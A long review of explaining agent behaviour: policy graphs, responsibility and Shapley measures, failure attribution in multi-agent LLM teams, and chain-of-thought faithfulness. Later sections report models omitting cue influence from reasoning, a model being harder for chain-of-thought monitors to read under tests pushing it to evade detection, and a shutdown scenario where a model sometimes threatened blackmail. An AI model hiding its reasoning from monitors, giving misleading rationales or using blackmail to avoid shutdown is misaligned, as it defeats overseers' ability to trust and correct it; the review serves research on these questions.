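*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds policy graphs from records of what an agent did, without a simulator or access to the agent's program. An observer describes each situation in a few simple terms, such as "behind a slowing car, left lane free". The graph records how often the agent took each action in each situation, and which situation followed.

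The observer then proposes a desire, which is an action the agent might want to perform in certain situations, such as driving through the junction without stopping. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire is the probability that it will do so from its current situation, summed over every possible path. Suppose a car behind a slowing vehicle moves left 80 per cent of the time and then gets through without stopping in 90 per cent of cases. The other 20 per cent of the time it stays in its lane and gets through without stopping in 30 per cent of cases. Its intention value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

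The observer needs a threshold for the intention value, above which they say that the car *intends* to drive through. A high threshold gives reliable explanations but leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained. In an invented example of 100 moments, the intention value is 0.95 in 30, 0.7 in another 30 and 0.3 in the remaining 40, so a threshold of 0.9 leaves 70 moments unexplained.

| Threshold | Moments with an intention | How often the agent fulfils it |
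|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 62% |

An accident investigator would probably choose a high threshold and accept that this leaves some moments without an intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that users also look at these moments, since they may reveal a desire nobody has thought of or behaviour that makes no sense.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, reports applying the method to records of real driving. She also points out a flaw in the intention value, which mixes how much the agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. She proposes comparing this value with the highest one the agent could achieve by always choosing the best action. In the example above, a car that always moved left would reach 0.9, so 0.78 is close to the maximum.

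This comparison helps to identify an agent that is not trying, but it is less useful when every action leads to the same result. A car on an empty road will get through the junction whichever lane it takes, so its value will be as high as possible even if it has no preference. Montese adds that existing methods generally assume one goal at a time, whereas a car that brakes during a lane change may have been pursuing both the lane change and safety until the two conflicted.

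Observation alone also cannot separate causes that always occur together. If every car that cuts in also brakes, the graph cannot show whether the cutting in or the braking makes vehicle 0 change lanes. A simulator can produce one without the other.

*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) tests whether a policy graph captures an agent's behaviour by turning the graph into a working copy of the agent and comparing how well the two perform. A large gap in performance means that the graph has missed something important. A small gap is less conclusive, because the two can perform similarly well while behaving differently.

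In follow-up work on agents that cooperate with a simulated human, Gimenez-Abalos reports that explanations became less reliable when the description of each situation left out information needed for cooperation. A graph of vehicle 0 that left out vehicle 1 would have the same problem. It would show the car changing lanes at this junction only some of the time, for no apparent reason.

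## Tests that trace a group's result to its members

Rerunning a simulation can show why vehicle 0 changed lanes. It can also show how much each member of a group contributed to a result, but the answer depends on what the investigator compares. Suppose a company has three agents, A, B and C, working on a task worth €12,000. The task needs A and at least one of B and C. All three take part, and the task succeeds.

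### One success, three answers

The simplest test is to remove one agent and compare the results. Without A, the task fails and the company loses 12. If only B or only C is removed, the company loses nothing, because the other is still there. But if a manager concluded from this that B and C were useless and switched both off, the company would lose the whole 12.

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid this problem. Each agent gets credit for the value it would add if the agents joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

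| Order of joining | Agent that completes the task |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the task in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 12 × 4/6 = 8. B and C complete it in one order each and get 2. In general, if *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can achieve, the Shapley value of agent *i* in a team of *n* is

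φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*. The values always add up to the whole team's result, a property called efficiency. However, the calculation needs the value of every possible group, and a team of 20 agents contains more than a million. Most of those groups will never have worked together, so an investigator would have to simulate them.

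*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, measures how close the result came to depending on each agent. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on that agent. The task already depends on A, so *k* is 0 and A's degree is 1. B and C each have a degree of 1/2, because the task would depend on either one only if the other were absent, which is one change. In the paper's example, a candidate wins an election among 11 voters. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1. If it is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

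| Measure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if removed | 12 | 0 | 0 | What would we lose without this agent if the others stayed? |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | How should we divide the result among the agents? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close did the result come to depending on this agent? |

A company deciding whether to stop paying for B needs the first measure, while one dividing a bonus or a repair bill needs the second. The third helps find weak points because, as Chockler and Halpern note, the system fails if it loses a component with a degree of 1.

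The first two measures, as calculated here, depend only on what each group *could* achieve, not on who did the work. If B finished the job before C had started, the losses and Shapley values would be unchanged. Degrees of responsibility can depend on the order of events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If the model records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, although his rock would have broken the bottle if hers had not. By the same reasoning, C would get no credit for arriving after B had finished.

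An agent's degree of responsibility can be quite different for a failure than for a success. Having a backup halves an agent's responsibility for a success. But suppose A turns up, B and C both stay away, and the task fails. Either B or C could have saved it by turning up, so each is fully responsible for the failure, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if B stayed away because it was 90 per cent sure that C would come, its degree of blame for the failure is 0.1. To calculate this, an investigator would need a record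 of what B had observed, and might have to decide what B should have known. The number would still not determine moral blame, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had.

### When the effect passes through other agents

These measures treat an agent's contribution as a single amount. But in a sequence of decisions, an action may matter mainly because of how other agents respond to it. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the effect an action has through other agents' responses from the effect it has through the environment.

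In one simulated example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of success. The drugs would have changed both the patient's condition and what the clinician and the AI did afterwards.

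To separate the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a third run. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then make the decisions they would have made after vasopressors.

| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Ventilation | As they were | 0% |
| Imagined mixture | Ventilation | As after vasopressors | 37.4% |
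| Full alternative | Vasopressors | As after vasopressors | 82% |

The later decisions account for 37.4 points of the effect (45.6 per cent), and the patient's condition accounts for 44.6 points (54.4 per cent). Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. They divide the second part among the patient's successive states, according to how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

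The split depends on what changes first in the table. If the patient could recover only with both vasopressors and the matching later decisions, the patient would not recover in the imagined mixture, and the method would attribute the whole effect to the patient's condition. If the treatment were changed before the later decisions, the method would attribute the whole effect to the clinician and the AI. Anyone who reports "54 per cent" should therefore say which order they used.

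The method also needs a model of the patient and the decision-makers. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models can fit the same records but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. They therefore add assumptions about how chance enters the process, which are easier to defend in a simulator than in a hospital.

### Which agent made the team fail?

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers usually have to read its logs themselves to find out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model could do this for them. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed tasks. 126 come from teams that a program assembled for a particular question, and these logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose members include a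 web browser and a file reader, and some run to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a log contains several such errors, they use the earliest one.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent mainly responsible, the decisive step and the reason, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They discussed these labels until everyone agreed, and then each checked another's work. This took 84 hours in all, or nearly half an hour per log.

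Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to name the agent and the step. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it identified a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The figures below are averages over tests that gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the agents' task and tests that did not.

| Method | Right agent, assembled teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
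|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report best results of 53.5 per cent for finding the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the decisive step, but these come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent and the worst for finding the step. Guessing would find the step 11.6 per cent of the time on average, so even the best method was only slightly better. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

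The methods were more useful when Zhang and colleagues combined the results across logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the member of Magentic-One that most often made the decisive error. Developers may therefore be able to use these methods to choose which agent to improve first, even if the explanations of single failures are often wrong.

Results have improved a great deal since. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the best published step accuracy as 52 per cent for the assembled teams and 28 per cent for Magentic-One. They compare these figures with rules that don't require reading the log. Always naming the first step is right 16 per cent of the time for the assembled teams, and always naming the last is right 12 per cent of the time for Magentic-One. Earlier, none of the three methods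 Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o beat the last-step rule on Magentic-One's logs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, reading one step at a time, barely beat it, at 13.8 per cent.

The improvement seems to come from specialised methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still reports poor results from simply asking a language model, and investigates whether models contain information about the error that they leave out of their answers. Even the best specialised methods identify the wrong step in most of Magentic-One's logs, so a developer would have to check their results.

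### Is there one decisive mistake?

These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, which are a good substitute for the truth only if each failure has one decisive mistake and the experts can find it. The experts read the logs and had to imagine what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Under the definition, they also had to imagine that every later action was correct. Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, even one the team could easily have recovered from. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be a subjective judgement.

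Choosing the earliest mistake can also hide shared responsibility for a failure. Suppose one agent copies the wrong figure from a website and a second agent, whose job is to check figures, misses the error. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1, and their Shapley values are equal. The benchmark's rule attributes the failure only to the agent that copied the figure. A developer who relied on that rule might never improve the checker, even though a better checker could catch many other errors.

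For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs and could blame as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed only 16 per cent, exactly two blamed 28 per cent, and only one blamed the remaining 56 per cent.

In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several valid explanations. They describe a case where experts disagree because they have different standards. One expects the team to search the web first, and another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so reading the log more carefully would not resolve their disagreement. Disagreement alone does not establish that several explanations are valid, because one expert may have missed an error that another noticed.

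In and colleagues also argue that language models are better at this work than earlier benchmarks suggested. They had each model analyse each log three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and scored how well the top of this ranking matched the experts' ranking, from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.79 on the assembled teams' short logs and 0.44 on Magentic-One's longer ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random order. The models clearly did better than chance, but the lower score on long logs suggests that the old benchmarks were not the only reason for the earlier poor results.

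How well experts agree also depends on the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that agreement among three annotators about the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for software engineering, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A customer-service agent's mistake can be obvious, such as cancelling the wrong flight, but programmers can disagree about which of many poor decisions made a piece of software fail.

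Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied single agents that served simulated airline and shop customers by changing records in a database. After each change, a program checked whether the right actions could still produce the result the customer wanted. Only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent) included a change that made that result impossible. In the others, the agent stopped too early, and the step labelled decisive is the one where it stopped. In one set of these failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 96 per cent of the time.

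The share of failures with a step that made success impossible varies widely. It was 87 per cent with a different agent and telephone-support tasks. Benchmarks should include this share, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend, because a high score means little if most labels follow a convention for assigning blame.

Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by creating failures with a known cause. The Who&When Pro benchmark was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failures. Unless a run failed by chance, the inserted error caused the failure, which is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because existing methods already solved nearly all of them. The labels also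 don't show whether another agent should have caught the error.

A benchmark can also accept answers that name more than one source of failure. *POIROT* (2026) describes a rehabilitation team with seven possible sources: three agents in clinical roles, a hardware platform, the patient, a parent or guardian, and the communication channels. An answer can name any combination of them, which gives 128 possible answers. This format could record that the copier, the checker, and a person were all at fault.

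### Helping people find the faulty agent

A method that is often wrong might still help if it gets people to look in the right place. In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked with teams of language-model agents, including two with little AI expertise. The interviewees wanted to see clearly which agent had done what, and to be able to trace a failure to an agent. One interviewee, describing a loop of three agents, asked which should get credit for what and said nobody knew.

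XAGEN turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, which light up as they become active. A language model judges whether each task met its goal, and a ring around the task shows how often it has succeeded. Users can comment on the results, change an agent's instructions and run the team again.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation tried XAGEN. They had to repair one team that designed a web page and another that wrote a survey of earlier research. The researchers had set up both teams to produce poor results. Each person used XAGEN for one task and raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool for the other, with 20 minutes per session. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best.

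Wang and colleagues conclude that XAGEN helped people locate failures more easily, but they measured only people's opinions. Because they had planted the faults themselves, they could have counted how many each person found and recorded how long it took. They leave these measures, and a technical test of each feature, to future work.

That test matters most for the language-model judge. Some participants copied its reasons directly into an agent's instructions, and one thought its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. Checking one task against its goal is probably easier than finding the decisive step in a long log, but the poor results on Who&When give good reason to measure how often the judge is wrong. If the judge attributes a failure to the wrong agent, a clear flowchart could make the mistake more convincing.

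### A bias that appears only in company

All these methods are used to find which members caused a group's result, but for some results no particular member is responsible. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how groups made up entirely of language-model agents settle on a shared name. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last few rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

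With each of the four language models tested, groups of 24 agents came to use a single name. If the agents had no preference, each name should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, none of the models had a statistically significant preference for either letter, but groups of each model still favoured one.

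The choices of one model, Llama 3.1, show how this happened. Agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first round and 48.7 per cent in their second, neither of which differs reliably from half. In the third round they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time. Most of the difference comes from agents whose first two rounds had both failed:

| First round (failed) | Second round (failed) | How often the agent returns to its first letter |
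|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% |

An unbiased agent would treat these mirror-image histories alike. Because M is slightly more common in the third round, later agents are more likely to succeed with it, so they keep using it until the whole group does.

Each agent's policy therefore contains the bias, but it appears only after experiences that other agents help to create. Testing an agent alone with an empty memory misses it. Giving a single agent invented histories and then swapping the letters would reveal it.

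All 24 agents use the same model and the same instructions, so no single agent is responsible for the result. Removing one would almost certainly leave the result unchanged. Shapley values would give each agent the same share, 1/24, which is correct but does not explain the result. A useful explanation would describe how agents react to two failures in a row and how the game spreads a small preference.

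A group's result seems easier to trace to particular members when some of them try to change it. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched.

The number of committed agents needed varied widely. With Llama 3 and the weaker letter (which groups seldom settled on), one agent in a group of 48, or 2 per cent, was enough. With Llama 2 and the stronger letter, it took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter switched with no committed agents. The models are not perfectly comparable, because Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and were in a larger group, but the letter also mattered when the model stayed the same.

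By the removal test, the single committed agent in the Llama 3 group would be to blame for the switch, because the group would probably have kept its letter without it. But the same agent would not have changed a group that used the stronger letter. An operator who only removed the agent would leave the group just as easy to tip.

Measures of responsibility also give odd results when the minority is larger. Suppose a group switches when it has at least six committed agents. If there are exactly six, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the switch depends on each of them. If a seventh joins, removing any one of them would not prevent the switch, so each agent's degree falls to 1/2, even though the first six behave as before. Both numbers are correct, but to prevent another switch, the operator would need to know the threshold of six and what in the other agents' behaviour sets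 it.

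## Tests of whether language-model agents report their real reasons

When asked why it picked M in the letter game, a language-model agent will nearly always give a fluent answer, perhaps that M seemed more likely to match its partner's choice. But the answer would leave out the bias that Ashery and colleagues found, which nobody could detect from a single agent's history.

An agent can also give the wrong reason for its choice. Suppose a language-model agent books travel for its owner. While checking dates in her email, it finds a message in which she praises an airline, so it books a flight with that airline. When she asks why, it answers that the flight was the best value. The model produced that answer by continuing the text in its context, which includes her request, the search results and the booking. A stranger who read the same text could have written an equally plausible answer.

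*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons to doubt language-model agents' explanations of their own behaviour. Language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision. Models may also write coherent but misleading rationales, for instance because they tend to agree with the user.

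The owner could look for the agent's reason in three places:

- *The chain of thought* the model wrote before booking. The model reads its own text as it goes along, so this text may have influenced the booking.
- *An answer given later.* This came after the booking and cannot have influenced it, though it may still be correct.
- *The model's internal activity* while it was choosing. This includes whatever produced the booking, but in the form of numbers.

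### The cue test

Researchers usually test a chain of thought with an intervention, much as an investigator reruns the lane change without vehicle 1:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the cue.

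Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions (the figures are invented). With the cue, 300 answers switch to the option it favours, and 120 of those chains of thought mention the cue, a rate of 40 per cent. But language models often give different answers to the same question, so some would have switched anyway. If 60 answers switch to the same option when the researchers repeat the questions without a cue, the cue probably caused only about 240 of the 300 switches. In the other 60, the cue had no influence for the model to report. If all 120 mentions come from the 240, the corrected rate is 120/240, or 50 per cent.

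The mention rate also does not measure how easily a cue sways the model. To find how often a cue sways the model without being mentioned, researchers multiply the share of answers that follow the cue by the share of those answers that do not mention it.

| | Follows the cue | Mentions it when following | Follows without mentioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% |
| Model B | 5% | 20% | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% |

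The cue appears in Model B's explanations half as often as in Model A's, but Model B's users would encounter unreported influence from the cue less than a quarter as often.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test. According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and the models' chains of thought did not mention this feature even though it affected their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used planted cues to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) lists their work among several studies that found chains of thought highly unfaithful.

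Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse.

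### Cues from users and cues from tools

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that the faithfulness of a chain of thought depends on the model, the task and how the reasoning is structured. One of those tests found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but it used only hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user.

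The travel agent, however, found its cue in an email rather than in its owner's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on topics such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of somebody's preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model could infer it. They counted the preference as mentioned only if the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

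All 15 models stated this decision more often when the preference came from the user than when identical text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also stated it more often for summaries than for raw material. An agent that picks up a preference from a raw email, as the travel agent did, is therefore in the condition where models reported their decisions least often.

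Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The gap in silent influence between tools and users grew for four models and shrank for seven, but in four of those seven it shrank mostly because silent influence from the user's message had increased.

These results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers wrote the tool call in advance, so the models made only one step and did not choose it. Second, an answer that matches a planted preference is weaker evidence of influence than an answer that switches when the cue is added. Gema and colleagues counted only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But each preference had two sides, so a model that chose a side for some other reason could match the planted preference up to half the time. The models matched it between 43 and 58 per cent of the time. The cue may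 therefore not have influenced some of the answers that failed to mention it, and if cues from tools had less influence, that alone would explain part of the gap.

Gema and colleagues also measured monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect something about a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. Another language model, the monitor, read the transcripts and estimated how far each answer was tailored to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02 when the cue came from the user, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor's score rose slightly in both cases.

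### When a task needs the text

The cue test may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that omitting a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful, because calling it unfaithful assumes that a model's computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember intermediate results. METR concludes that its experiments suggest the scratchpad might contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice.

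The post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes a distinction by Emmons and colleagues between reasoning as rationalisation and reasoning as computation. On this view, the difficulty of the task matters. If a hint says the answer is C, a model can copy it and then write a justification for C. If the hint is useful only after a long calculation, the model may have to do the calculation in its chain of thought, where a reader can see it.

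A long enough calculation by a language model should leave traces in the text it writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explain that a standard model passes text through a fixed number of layers before producing each new piece of text. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

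Models can do short calculations without writing out the steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps, and researchers could see 21 and then 42 appear inside the model. Researchers have to measure how much a model can do without writing it down, and the amount may increase as models improve.

An agent's chain of thought is better evidence about decisions that require written working than about those that don't. A language-model travel agent may need to write out its working to fit three meetings in two cities around a limited number of flights, but it can favour an airline because of an email without calculating anything. Many of the reasons people want to know about, such as whose preference prevailed or which message the agent believed, also involve no calculation.

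The distinction also explains much of the disagreement about whether chains of thought are useful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A developer looking for signs of a complicated harmful plan can accept that and still find them worth reading. The travel agent's owner wants to know whether one stated reason is true, which is harder to establish from the text.

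Developers may not always be able to rely on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI deliberately pushed the model to escape detection, so they do not show that Astra misleads people about its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But it concludes that developers need ways of checking models besides reading the chain of thought.

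Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Such designs would weaken the mechanical argument, because a model that can loop has less need to write things down.

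### Can an answer given afterwards be right?

An explanation given after an action can help people predict the next action, even though it cannot have caused the first. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how that model would answer a similar question about a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

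This is the prediction gain used in experiments with people, except that Mayne and colleagues divide it by the room left for improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 86 per cent with one, the explanation provides 30 per cent of the possible gain (0.06/0.20). In the experiment, explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible gain. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead.

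A model's own explanations also helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the others were stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign of self-knowledge, which would contradict the claim that models have no access to their own processes. But if the same tendencies shape a model's answers and its explanations, its explanations would predict its behaviour better than another model's even if it had no access to how it made a particular decision.

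Some explanations were badly wrong, and in 5 to 15 per cent of cases all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading one. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It did not swerve, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although the same principle implied that it would not.

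The predictors were language models and the questions had two possible answers, so the experiment cannot show how much people would learn from an agent's account of a long task. But developers can train models on the results of such interventions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trained models this way to predict what influenced their answers, and the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. At 0.66, a model's account would still leave more than half of the variation in influence unexplained.

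### From reasoning to action

An agent might reason one way and act another. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for this in simulated poker, where every decision had a reference action. Wang distinguished two ways it could happen. The agent's decision might not follow from its reasoning, or its action might not match its decision.

The agents almost never acted against their stated decisions. When they had to put the decision in a marked place, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted differently from it 0.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 per cent. When Wang extracted the decision from ordinary prose instead, the mismatch appeared to be 22 to 26 per cent, largely because of errors in reading the text. Anyone who compares an agent's words with its actions should check for such errors first.

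The real gaps were between reasoning and decision. In a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, it stated a rule and then misapplied it, nearly always by playing too cautiously. A person who read the rule would understand the agent's aim but expect it to take more risks than it did.

Another test is to alter the agent's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an audit forced an agent to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the agent added the reasoning afterwards as a justification. That may be so, but a well-informed agent ought to reach the same answer even when given a false premise. A fairer test would alter a premise that the agent had no other way of checking, such as the price of a flight.

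### Reasons that come from other agents

In a mixed society, an agent's reason may be something another agent told it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and answered again. For comparison, copies also reconsidered the same questions without seeing each other's responses.

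When an agent changed its answer, Batra and colleagues went back to the point before it had written any new reasoning and forced it to choose. The table shows how often that choice matched the answer it later gave.

| Model | Changed after reading other agents | Changed after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

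In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer after reading other agents, then, it already had the new answer before it wrote any reasoning for it. That reasoning may still be true, since another agent's argument could have convinced it and it might be restating that argument. But if it presents the argument as its own, it leaves out what changed its mind.

The stated source of a message also affected its influence. Identical text had a different influence when the researchers attributed it to the receiving agent instead of another one, and a stated track record had more influence than professional status. An explanation that mentioned only the argument would therefore be incomplete. These are small models answering questions with fixed options, so the percentages may be quite different for larger agents.

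An agent can even accept another agent's wrong answer when it has better evidence of its own. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single messages passed from one agent to the next. The receiver had enough evidence to answer correctly, but a wrong message made it more likely to give the wrong answer the message contained. If such an agent reported that it had relied on the evidence, an investigator might look for a fault in the evidence and overlook the message.

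Compared with reconsidering alone, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. An operator who asked each agent about such a question would get the same wrong answer from all three, so several agents that give the same reason may amount to one source.

### Looking inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to look for reasons that a model has not written down. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They can then list the words whose patterns are most active at a given moment.

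Researchers gave Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

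The swaps show more than a correlation, because editing the word list would have changed nothing if the list merely reflected a decision made elsewhere in the network. The researchers also split the model's internal representation of the unstated step into the part their method can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected it in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when they held the readable part fixed.

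Some of what a model reports about itself comes from its internal patterns of activity. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a gain in prediction, but it covers only one word the model was about to produce.

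Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary, describes a case in which Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its suspicion that the situation was a test may have been one reason it had behaved well. Suppressing the patterns could also have had other effects, so the result does not show how much of the behaviour the suspicion explains.

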